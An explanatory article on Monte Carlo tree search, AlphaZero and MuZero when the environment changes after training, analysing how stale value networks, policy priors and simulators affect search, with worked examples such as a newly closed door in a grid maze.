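# AlphaZero-style search and plain Monte Carlo tree search when the environment changes

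## What a tree search simulates with, and which parts can go out of date

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses an action by simulating what might follow from it. From the present situation, a program plays out many possible futures, keeps their opening moves in a tree, and averages how well they end. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) dates the method to 2006, when Rémi Coulom added a tree to the older practice of judging a Go position by playing random games from it. Within a few years, Go programs rose from medium to strong amateur level. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, keeps the tree but replaces the random games with a trained neural network. MuZero, its 2019 successor, adds a network that predicts what each action leads to, so the search can run without the rules of the game.

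All of these programs depend on parts that were written or trained beforehand. If the environment changes afterwards (a road closes, a floor turns slippery), some of those parts are still accurate and others are out of date. The results of an experiment on such changes are hard to interpret without knowing which parts its designers updated.

### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the environment's dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward for each transition and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

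One example is the 8 by 8 grid maze in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025). The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with a gap towards its left or right end. The squares are the states, and the four one-square moves are the actions. Transitions are deterministic. A step into a free square always succeeds, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was, without penalty.

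The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on,

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\big],$$

where $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards of successive moves and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1, that $\gamma$ is 0.95, and that the gaps lie in the outermost columns. With the upper gap on the left and the lower gap on the right, the shortest route takes 14 moves, and under the best policy the starting square is worth $0.95^{13}$, about 0.51. Swap the gaps and the shortest route doubles to 28 moves, which brings the starting square down to about 0.25.

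The swap changes only the few entries of $P$ for steps into and out of the gap squares, but it changes the values over most of the grid above the lower wall. Values below that wall stay the same, because an agent there has already passed both gaps. A local change in the dynamics can therefore make stored values wrong far from where the change happened, while leaving other values in the same table correct.

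### The four steps of the search

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the best-known selection rule for MCTS, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). The method assumes a generative model of the MDP, which is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. Every simulation starts at the root of the tree, which is the agent's current state, and goes through four steps.

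The first step is selection. The program walks down the tree built so far, and in each state $s$ it takes the action with the highest score

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=\bar{Q}(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average return of the simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times $a$ was tried there, and $C$ is a constant set by the user. The left-hand term is larger for actions that have done well, and the right-hand term is larger for actions with few tries. In a toy case from Plaat, with $C=1$, one simulation through action $a$ has ended in a win and one through action $b$ in a loss. The scores are then 1.83 and 0.83, so the next simulation goes through $a$. That visit raises the score of $b$ to about 1.05, even though $b$ has not been tried again. An action that looks bad early on is therefore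 eventually given another try.

In the next step, expansion, the program reaches a state with an untried action, simulates that action, and adds the resulting state to the tree as a new leaf. The evaluation step then estimates the leaf's value. Plain MCTS does this with a rollout, in which the simulator plays random moves from the leaf until the episode ends or hits a length limit, and the program adds up the rewards. In the last step, backup, the program adds the result to the running average of every action on the path back to the root.

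The search budget is the number of simulations the program runs before each real action. Plaat gives 1,000 to 10,000 as typical. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the root action with the most visits, observes the new state, and searches again from there.

A random rollout estimates the value of the leaf under random play, in whatever environment the simulator implements. Random play is a weak standard. In the maze, an agent that moves at random will seldom get through both gaps within 50 moves, so most rollouts from the start would return zero and give the search no basis for comparing moves. In Go, the averages carried some information about the quality of a position, which was enough when combined with a search tree. As the tree grows, selection determines more of each simulated future and random play determines less. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for an MDP with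 a finite horizon, the bias of the estimated payoff at the root after $n$ simulations is of order $\log(n)/n$, and the probability of picking a wrong action at the root falls to zero at a polynomial rate.

That guarantee concerns the MDP inside the simulator. Give the program an outdated simulator and it converges, just as reliably, on the best action for the old environment. Give it a current one and the very next search reflects the change in full, since a random rollout carries nothing over from earlier experience. (Competitive Go programs did carry something over. Their playouts followed small stored patterns with good replies, and such patterns can go stale too. "Plain MCTS" means the version without them.)

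### What AlphaZero changes

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) replaced the rollout with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a number $v$, which estimates how the game will end, and a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities over moves, called the policy prior. When the search adds a leaf, the program runs the network once and backs up $v$. The selection rule, a variant of UCT named PUCT, weights its exploration term by $\mathbf{p}$, so the first simulations go to moves that training favoured.

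The network learns both outputs from games that the program plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move. After each game, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual outcome of the game ($-1$, 0 or $+1$), $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution over moves that the search arrived at, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The value output moves towards results that really occurred, and the prior moves towards the choices of a full search.

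The network's value $v$ and a rollout therefore estimate quite different things. A rollout gives a noisy estimate of how weak play turns out under the simulator's current rules, while $v$ is a much less noisy estimate of how strong play turns out under the training rules. If the two sets of rules are the same, the network is far more useful. If they differ, it is unclear how much of its estimate still holds.

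Transitions in AlphaZero still come from a simulator. Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the game rules, which the search uses to produce the position after each move, rule out illegal moves, and recognise and score finished games. When a simulated line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the simulator's result instead of the network's estimate. So if a search in the altered maze reaches the goal square, the true reward goes into the averages, whatever the network would have estimated.

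The simulator and the network are separate pieces of software, so an engineer can replace one without changing the other. In their experiments, Tamassia and Böhmer train a network on a maze with the gaps in one arrangement, then move the gaps. The search queries the new maze but evaluates leaves with the old network. They also run a version that selects with plain UCT, which removes the old policy prior but keeps the old values.

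### What MuZero changes

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the simulator from the search as well. MuZero has three learned functions. A representation function $h$ turns the recent observations (board positions, or frames of a video game) into a hidden state $s^0$, which is a block of numbers. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

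$$r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k).$$

A prediction function $f$ then outputs a policy and a value for each hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. Training runs the three functions together for five imagined steps at a time and adjusts them to bring their predicted rewards, values and policies closer to the targets. It does not require a hidden state to look like the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct it.

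Inside the search tree, AlphaZero uses the game's rules to compute transitions, determine legal moves and detect the end of a game. MuZero relies on its network for all three. The network predicts the transitions. The environment supplies the legal moves only at the root, and deeper in the tree MuZero relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in training. The search doesn't treat the end of a game specially, so it can continue past a checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

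While the rules stay fixed, searching with a learned model weakens play very little. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The search is less reliable after the rules change, because its only information about the real environment is the observation at the root and the list of legal moves there. If the gaps in the maze move, the observation may show the new walls while $g$ still moves the imagined agent through the place where the old gap was. Training on a single maze doesn't require a network to read the walls from the observation, though a network trained on many different mazes might have learned to.

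An engineer also cannot repair MuZero by replacing $g$ with an updated simulator, because $g$ works on hidden states that have no meaning outside the network. One could have a simulator produce each new state, encode it with $h$, and apply $f$ to the result, but this would be equivalent to AlphaZero.

### What a "real" rollout is

People sometimes sum up the difference between these programs as "learned-model rollouts versus real-environment rollouts". The phrase causes trouble at both ends.

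The planning literature uses "model" more narrowly than everyday talk about AI, where the word covers any trained network. Moerland (2021), in *The Intersection of Planning and Learning*, defines a model as reversible access to the MDP's dynamics, known or learned. Reversible means that the program can go back to a state and try another action from it. By this definition, AlphaZero's model is its simulator, not its network, which doesn't predict transitions. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing AlphaZero's dynamics as given and only the "global solution" (a value or policy function that covers every state) as learned. If the simulator is current, an AlphaZero search therefore gets true transitions, and its errors come only from the network and the limited search budget.

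Plain MCTS almost never tries out actions in the real world, because it has to return to the same state for each simulation. A search of 800 simulations starts from that state 800 times. Moerland points out that an action in the real world is permanent, so the agent has to continue from wherever it ends up. Someone would have to carry a robot back to its starting place after every attempt, and a self-driving car that crashed into a wall while testing a turn could not try again.

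*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of access to a simulator. With online access, the agent can only step forward or restart from an initial state, which is the closest match to the real world. With local access, it can also return to any state it has seen before. With random access, it can query any state and action. MCTS needs only local access, which software can easily provide by saving a copy of the simulator's state at the root and reloading it before each simulation. With online access alone, the search could in principle restart the episode and replay every move up to the present, but this works only if nothing is random, and it takes more computation the longer the episode has run.

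In an ordinary MDP, the state stays fixed while the agent plans. If the environment keeps running, the state can change before the search finishes, and being able to undo actions would not prevent this. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that continue during planning. An AlphaZero-style planner runs 32 simulations per frame, at roughly nine frames a second on a high-end graphics processor, so a search of 128 simulations takes four frames, during which the ghosts in Pac-Man move. Meanwhile, a fast policy without search chooses the moves. The planner simulates those moves too, so that its chosen action suits the state the game will be in when the search ends.

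Some authors, such as Oh (2026) in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, call a sequence of real interactions a trajectory and reserve "rollout" for a sequence generated by a model or planner. Under that definition, "real-environment rollout" is a contradiction, and the phrase is best read as a rollout in an up-to-date simulator. The looser wording probably persists because in most experiments the "real" environment is itself a program, and the experimenter can give the search an exact copy.

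### Which parts are out of date in which case

After the environment changes, the choices that matter most are where the search gets its transitions and what evaluates the leaves. Together they give six cases. The table assumes that nobody has retrained any network since the change.

| Case | Transitions | Leaf evaluation | What is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated plain MCTS | Current simulator | Random rollout | Nothing |
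| Updated AlphaZero | Current simulator | Old network | Leaf values and policy prior |
| Outdated plain MCTS | Outdated simulator | Random rollout | Transitions, and with them the rollouts |
| Outdated AlphaZero | Outdated simulator | Old network | Transitions, leaf values and policy prior |
| Learned-model MCTS | Learned dynamics model | Random rollout inside the learned model | Transitions and rollouts, on top of any errors in the learning |
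| MuZero | Learned dynamics model | Old network | Transitions, leaf values and policy prior, on top of any errors in the learning |

An engineer would probably meet updated AlphaZero first, because correcting a friction coefficient in a simulator is much quicker than retraining a network. Training AlphaZero for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Updated AlphaZero is also the only case in which the tree combines true transitions with stale values, so a deep enough search can find evidence against its own network. In outdated AlphaZero, the simulator and the network are wrong but consistent with each other, so nothing inside the search reveals the error.

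The table also helps in judging whether a comparison is fair. To measure how useful an old network still is, plain MCTS and AlphaZero should be compared on the same simulator. Comparing MuZero with plain MCTS that has an updated simulator changes both the source of the transitions and the leaf evaluation, so the result mixes the two effects.

### Kinds of change, and who knows about them

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest vocabulary for describing how an environment changes. It is a software toolkit that makes the physics of standard reinforcement learning test problems vary over time. Its transition function is $P(s' \mid s,a,\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for parameters of the environment, such as gravity, an object's mass or the slipperiness of a surface, and no longer for the weights of a network. A second function, $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,t)$,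 determines how these parameters change over time.

In a single change, $\theta$ jumps once from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ and stays there. The moved gaps in the maze are one example. Another is the toolkit's version of Frozen Lake, a small grid of ice on which the agent moves in its intended direction only with a certain probability. The experimenters change that probability from its default to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, which alters transitions on practically every square, whereas the moved gaps altered only a handful. Changes can also happen repeatedly within one episode, or only between episodes.

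In a continuous change, the parameters drift as the agent acts. On the grid problems, the probability of moving as intended falls gradually until it reaches a threshold. In one CartPole example, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pole gains 0.1 units of mass at every step. NS-Gym gives a planner a stationary snapshot of the environment but not its future changes, so that no agent can benefit from knowing them in advance. Even the best-informed planner is therefore slightly out of date at the bottom of its search tree. In the CartPole example, a search that looks 20 steps ahead would end with a simulated pole 2 units lighter than the one the agent will have to balance.

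NS-Gym lets the user choose among three levels of notification when the environment changes, or turn notification off. Basic notification gives the agent a yes-or-no flag for each parameter, showing whether it has changed. Detailed notification adds the size of the change. For a single number such as a mass, this is the difference between the old and new values. For a probability distribution, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The third level provides a full environment model, a snapshot in which a planner can search.

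A planner such as MCTS cannot run without a simulator, so it always receives a snapshot of the environment, and the notification setting determines which one. The snapshot shows the current environment if the agent gets detailed notification, and the original environment otherwise. An agent with basic notification is therefore told that its simulator is wrong but has no better one to search with. The results that Keplinger and colleagues report for MCTS or AlphaZero "without notification" are the outdated cases in the table.

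The levels involve two different jobs, which Keplinger and colleagues assign to separate components. A runtime monitor, which might be an ordinary anomaly detector, detects a change, and a model updater rebuilds the transition function. Detecting a change is usually easier. A driver notices within seconds that the road has become slippery, but would struggle to estimate the friction. Keplinger and colleagues survey eleven earlier formulations of changing environments, only two of which let the agent know the new parameters.

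## How an outdated value network and policy prior mislead the search

In updated AlphaZero, the simulator is current and only the network is old. Apart from the limited search budget, all the error comes from the network's value estimates and policy prior. Searching deeper reduces the damage from wrong value estimates, while running more simulations reduces the influence of a wrong prior, however deep they go.

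### How a wrong value travels up the tree

In the notation of Tamassia and Böhmer, slightly simplified, AlphaZero's selection rule PUCT gives action $a$ in node $x$ the score

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(x,a)=\bar{Q}(xa)+C\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1+N(xa)}.$$

Here $xa$ is the node that the action leads to, $\bar{Q}$ is a node's average return, $N$ counts visits, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior and $C$ is a constant. The bonus on the right is largest for actions with a high prior and few visits. The average follows a recursion,

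$$\bar{Q}(x)=r(x)+\frac{\gamma}{N(x)}\Big(v_\theta(x)+\sum_a N(xa)\,\bar{Q}(xa)\Big),$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for entering $x$ and $v_\theta(x)$ is the network's value estimate. When the program first adds a node, $N(x)$ is 1 and there are no children, so the estimate supplies the whole average apart from the reward. After ten visits its share has dropped to a tenth, and the children's averages supply the rest. But each of those averages began as a network estimate too. Multiplying out the recursion for an action at the root gives

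$$\bar{Q}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_i+\gamma^{d_i}\,v_\theta(\ell_i)\big),$$

where simulation $i$ collects discounted rewards $R_i$ and stops at leaf $\ell_i$, which lies $d_i$ moves below the root. If the episode ends at the leaf, its value counts as zero and the return consists of true rewards alone.

With $\gamma=0.95$, a leaf three moves down that the network rates 0.4 too high adds an error of $0.95^3\times0.4$, or about 0.34, at the root. If nine more simulations go through the same root action and end at correctly rated leaves, the error in that action's average value falls to about 0.034. The search never re-evaluates the leaf, so it can reduce the error only by averaging in values from other simulations.

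Averaging over leaves corrects a bad value estimate only if the other leaves' estimates are right, and after a change in the dynamics they often aren't. Swapping the gaps in the maze makes the estimates wrong over most of the grid above the lower wall, and mostly in the same direction within any one neighbourhood, so further simulations there repeat the error. The average can still come down because the factor $\gamma^{d_i}$ shrinks as leaves get deeper and because the rewards $R_i$ come from the current simulator. In *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments*, a master's thesis that preceded the work with Böhmer, Tamassia (2025) points out that rewards may arrive too late to help when they are sparse or planning time is short.

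The search is also more likely to detect a value that is too high than one that is too low. It runs more simulations through a square with an inflated value, and these eventually reveal the error. When the value is too low, as with the old rating of a square that a new opening has brought close to the goal, the search visits the square only because of the exploration bonus.

### A newly closed door

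Tamassia and Böhmer describe an agent in front of a door that was open during training and is now shut. Walking into the door carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so, in their words, "wrongly estimated values can only be reduced by discounting". This reduction is slow.

Suppose the network rates the state in front of the door at 0.9, which was correct while the door was open, and correctly rates the detour at 0.5. The discount factor is 0.95. The first simulation that goes forward bumps into the door and lands in the same state, which the network again rates at 0.9, so the return is $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. The next one bumps twice before it reaches a new leaf, and in general the $k$-th such simulation returns $0.9\times0.95^k$.

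A single leaf has to lie 12 bumps deep before its return falls below 0.5, since $0.9\times0.95^{11}$ is 0.512 and $0.9\times0.95^{12}$ is 0.486. The search compares averages, however, and the early, barely discounted returns stay in the average. After $n$ simulations it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.9\times0.95^k=\frac{17.1\,(1-0.95^n)}{n},$$

which is 0.504 for $n=24$ and 0.494 for $n=25$. So 25 simulations have to run into the door before the detour looks better. (Counting the undiscounted 0.9 as an extra first return makes it 27.) This assumes that every simulation through the forward action keeps bumping. If the search also tries the detour once from each new node, the average crosses over after 26 or 27 simulations, so the simplification makes little difference.

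Discounting doesn't reduce correct estimates in the same way. Each step along a good route brings the goal closer, so the values of the states rise by just enough to cancel the extra discounting. The detour's estimated value therefore stays at 0.5 however far the search follows it.

The count depends heavily on what a bump does and on the discount factor:

| What happens at the door | Bumps until one leaf falls below 0.5 | Simulations until the average does |
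|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put, discount 0.95 | 12 | 25 |
| Agent stays put, discount 0.99 | 59 | 130 |
| Agent lands one step farther from the goal each time, discount 0.95 | 6 | 12 |
| Agent stays put and pays 0.1 per bump, discount 0.95 | 3 | 5 |

Tamassia's thesis derives the general pattern behind the first three rows. If the agent follows its old policy for $n$ steps and meets the obstacle after $t$ of them, the estimate is multiplied by $\gamma^{\,n-t}$ when the agent stays in place, and by $\gamma^{\,2(n-t)}$ when each attempt moves it back a step. The last row shows how much a small penalty helps by putting evidence of the change directly into the rewards that the search uses. With no discount and no penalty, the average would never fall.

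Even 25 simulations are not enough to change the agent's move, because AlphaZero usually plays the most visited action and the forward action has 25 visits by then. A purely greedy search that tried the detour once at the start would have to visit it 25 more times to put it ahead, for a total of 51 simulations. An agent limited to fewer simulations walks into the door. Standard implementations discard the tree after every real move, so the agent then searches again from the same state with the same network and, unless randomness changes the result, makes the same choice until the episode ends.

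### How much a deeper tree helps

The example suggests that an error matters less the deeper it lies, and a standard bound makes this precise. Assume that the transitions are exact and that the value estimates are wrong by at most $e$ in any state. Consider first an agent that looks one step ahead, adding the reward for each action to $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. Each total is off by at most $\gamma e$. If the agent picks the wrong action, the estimate for that action may be $\gamma e$ too high and the one for the best action $\gamma e$ too low, so the choice costs at most $2\gamma e$. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses is

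$$2\gamma e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on controllers that replan at every step, states this bound as a lemma. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a version that also accounts for model error and reduces to the same formula when the model is exact.

For $h$ steps, imagine that the agent works backwards from the leaves. One exact step of lookahead turns values with error $e$ into values with error at most $\gamma e$, because the rewards are right and discounting shrinks whatever is wrong. After $h-1$ such steps the error is at most $\gamma^{h-1}e$. The agent's actual choice is a one-step lookahead on these improved values, so putting $\gamma^{h-1}e$ in place of $e$ gives

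$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2\gamma^{h}e}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses a similar case that also includes errors in the transitions. Its bound, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* restates, has $1-\gamma^h$ in the denominator. This smaller bound suits an agent that carries out all $h$ planned steps before planning again, whereas AlphaZero plans again after each step.

The closed door shows where the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from. Taking the detour immediately is worth 0.5. Bumping into the door once first reduces this to $0.95\times0.5$, or 0.475, a loss of 0.025. An agent that bumps into the door forever loses $0.025/(1-0.95)$, or 0.5, which is the full value of the detour.

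The bound is a weak guarantee, though. With $e=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.95$, it doesn't drop below 1, the largest loss possible when the only reward is a 1 at the goal, until the lookahead is 55 steps long, whereas 12 steps were enough in the door example. The bound is this loose because it covers the case where errors favour the wrong action in every state the agent visits, and an old network is seldom wrong so systematically. It is more useful for showing how much extra depth helps. Each extra step reduces the bound by 5% here, but by only 1% when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

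A tree that spreads its simulations widely gains little from this. With four actions per state, the first four levels contain 340 nodes and the fifth adds another 1,024. A budget of 800 simulations therefore covers four levels completely, which cuts the leaf error by 19 per cent. Doubling the budget completes the fifth level and raises the reduction to 23 per cent. Looking 12 steps ahead in every direction would take about 17 million leaves, while a single line of 12 steps takes 12 simulations. Real search trees are uneven and follow promising lines further, but according to Tamassia's thesis, trees grown with UCT-type rules tend to stay shallow because the exploration bonus keeps sending simulations to alternatives at every node. The bound also assumes that the search chooses perfectly among all $h$-step plans. A search that runs out of budget adds its own error, which the formula in *TD-M(PC)$^2$*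 includes as a separate term.

In the worst case, a tree search with exact transitions can take extremely long to correct itself. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, built an example from a chain of $D$ decisions. At each one, the agent can leave and collect a reward or continue without one. Leaving at once pays $1-1/D$, each later exit pays $1/D$ less, and only the end of the chain pays 1, so the agent must pass steadily worse exits to reach the best outcome. UCT's exploration bonus relies on the returns at a node being independent draws from one distribution. In a tree, the returns depend on choices further down that keep changing, so the search can settle on a bad branch without enough evidence. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proofs and extended them to AlphaZero's rule. The total reward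 lost during the search grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$, a double exponential in the length of the chain.

An old network could produce a similar series of discouraging estimates in an environment whose true rewards are harmless, though how often this happens is a separate question. Orseau and Munos note that in their deterministic chain, a program that never visits the same finished state twice would escape the bound. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with the limited number of simulations available during a game. Even so, the worst-case results show that a search with true transitions will not always overcome a bad network within a reasonable budget.

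### The policy prior

Correct values would not be enough if the search hardly ever tried the right action. How strongly the prior holds it back follows from a result by Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that the shares of visits that AlphaZero gives to the actions in a state approximate the solution of an optimisation problem,

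$$\bar{\pi}=\arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a q_a\,y_a-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,y)\Big],\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

Here $y$ ranges over all ways of dividing the visits among the actions, $q_a$ is the search's current estimate for action $a$, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $N$ is the number of simulations through the state, and $c$ is the constant in PUCT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far $y$ departs from the prior. The first term rewards visits to good actions and the second penalises departures from the prior. Its weight $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times the budget halves the pull of the prior. The solution has a simple form,

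$$\bar{\pi}(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-q_a},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen to make the shares add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues rewrite the PUCT bonus as $\lambda_N$ times the ratio of an action's prior to its current share of the visits. The action with the highest score is then the one for which an extra visit raises the objective fastest, so each simulation moves the visit shares a small step toward a higher objective. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, each action's share after $N$ simulations would be within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of its share in the solution.

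Applied to the door, the formula shows how expensive a stale prior can be. Suppose that the search has somehow got both action values exactly right, 0.475 for going forward and 0.5 for the detour. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and the second-best action, is then 0.025. Let the old prior give 0.99 to going forward and 0.01 to the detour, and set $c$ to 1. With 800 simulations, the detour gets about 3 per cent of the visits. For two actions the shares become equal when

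$$N\approx\left(\frac{2c\,(p_1-p_2)}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the priors of the old favourite and the better action, and $\Delta$ is the action gap. Here that takes about 6,100 simulations. With a gap of 0.2 it would take fewer than 100. A stale prior therefore does its damage mainly where the right and wrong actions are close in value, and each such mistake costs little by itself, though the door shows how small losses can add up.

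The search may also take a long time to try the better action even once. The PUCT bonus for an untried action is its prior times $C\sqrt{N}$. If $C$ is 1, the program starts untried actions at an estimate of zero, and the old favourite averages 0.5, the search first tries an action with a prior of 0.01 after about 2,700 simulations. Programs that add every child of a node before choosing among them avoid this delay.

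Increasing the exploration constant has limited benefit because, as Tamassia and Böhmer point out, exploration under PUCT also follows the old network. In the formula above, a larger $c$ makes $\lambda_N$ larger. Switching to plain UCT removes the old prior. Grill and colleagues show that UCT's visits follow a similar rule with a different measure of distance, which pulls them towards equal shares for all actions, and this pull also fades roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. However, UCT has to use simulations on every action at every node, which makes the tree shallower and allows more of the old value network's error to affect the search result.

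Visit counts also respond slowly when a search finds a high-value leaf, such as the goal at the end of a detour, because many more simulations have to pass that way before the visit shares reflect it. Grill and colleagues tested a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution $\bar{\pi}$ in place of visit counts for acting, searching and training. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions, it scored far higher than ordinary MuZero when both used 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations upwards, their scores were similar. The game's rules didn't change in these tests, and the exact solution also contains the prior, so the results show only how much a small simulation budget hurts performance even when the network is up to date.

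### What random rollouts estimate

Plain MCTS uses no network, so it has neither of these problems. In *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the choice as one between "low-variance but biased" estimates from an old value function and "potentially high-variance but unbiased" ones from a search in the current simulator. They are right about the old value function, but their claim about the search is true only with a qualification about what the search estimates.

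A random rollout that runs to the end of the episode gives an unbiased estimate of the value of random play, but this is usually far below the value of good play, which the agent needs to estimate. Suppose action $A$ leads to a state where one of four moves wins and the others lose, while action $B$ guarantees 0.5. With correct play $A$ is worth 1, but random rollouts average 0.25, which ranks it below $B$. Adding one more level to the tree corrects this, which more rollouts alone can't do, because the search can then find the winning move and return to it. Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence theorem covers this growth of the tree, but some of the bias remains at any finite budget.

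Rollouts are also noisy. Suppose a random player reaches the goal in 2 per cent of attempts after one action and 3 per cent after another. Telling the two actions apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) takes roughly 2,000 rollouts for each. A network returns the same estimate every time from a single evaluation.

In front of the closed door, random rollouts may estimate the state's value less accurately than the old network does. The true value is 0.5. The network estimates 0.9, an error of 0.4, while the rollouts almost never reach the goal and so give an estimate close to zero, an error of nearly 0.5. The rollouts still do less harm because they are about equally wrong for both actions and give the search little basis for choosing between them, whereas the network's estimates strongly favor the worse action. Far from the door, where the network still ranks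 the actions correctly, it guides the search better than the rollouts do.

Random rollouts are biased before the environment changes, and their bias stays much the same afterwards. Plain MCTS with a current simulator therefore performs about as well as it would have if the new environment had been the original one.

### The case for an old value function

The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas is more optimistic about old value functions. In *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2021), he argues that lookahead with a current model removes most of the error in a value function, including error caused by a change in the system. In his view, offline training only supplies a starting point, which the lookahead then corrects.

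The argument rests on Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Solving it for all states gives the optimal values. Bertsekas shows that acting by one-step lookahead on an approximate value function is equivalent to one step of Newton's method on this equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting easier problem. Close to the solution, the error after a step is proportional to the square of the error before it, so a small error shrinks quickly. A change in the environment produces a different Bellman equation. But if the lookahead uses the new model, it is a Newton step on the new equation, and the old value function is only a somewhat worse starting guess. Looking $h$ steps ahead improves the guess $h-1$ times before the Newton step.

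Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a system simple enough to solve by hand. The state is a single number $x$, which the controller has to bring to zero. A control input $u$ moves it to $x+bu$. Each step adds a penalty of $x^2+ru^2$, with $r=0.5$, and the total penalty from $x$ is $Kx^2$, so a lower $K$ is better. The controller is designed for $b=2$, but $b$ then changes. For a range of new values of $b$, Bertsekas compares the new optimal controller, the old policy, and a lookahead that evaluates each option by simulating the old policy in the new system. The lookahead stays very close to the optimum even where the old policy does much worse.

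AlphaZero reads the old values from its network instead of simulating the old policy again. Bertsekas's formulas cover that case too. The table gives $K$ for a halving of $b$ and for a tenfold reduction.

| Controller | $b=1$ | $b=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| New optimum | 1.37 | 4.07 |
| Old policy without lookahead | 1.58 | 6.41 |
| One-step lookahead, old value function | 1.37 | 6.91 |
| Three-step lookahead, old value function | 1.37 | 4.29 |
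| One-step lookahead, old policy simulated in the new system | 1.37 | 4.33 |

Bertsekas is clearly right about the moderate change. The old policy's cost is 16 per cent above the optimum, and a single step of lookahead on the old values removes nearly all of the excess. After the large change, the same procedure does worse than no lookahead. The old value function comes from a system in which one push nearly brought $x$ to zero, so it greatly understates the cost of leaving $x$ large, and the lookahead pushes too gently. Two more steps of lookahead correct most of this problem, as does simulating the old policy in the new system, because the simulation measures that policy's current cost.

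Bertsekas acknowledges that the Newton step works only if the starting guess lies within a certain region around the solution. Longer lookahead enlarges this region. If there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1, a long enough lookahead finds the optimal action however bad the old values are. The argument also assumes that the controller learns of the change almost at once.

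Whether a change falls inside the region depends partly on the kind of problem. In the one-number system, a slightly wrong value function leads to a slightly wrong push. At the closed door there are only two actions, and one-step lookahead on the old values always selects the one valued at 0.855 over the one valued at 0.5, so the agent never gets past. A single rollout of the old policy from there would expose the mistake, because the policy would bump into the door until the episode ended and return zero. But rollouts might not reveal the way out. If the old policy turns back towards the door from every square of the detour, rollouts from those squares return zero too.

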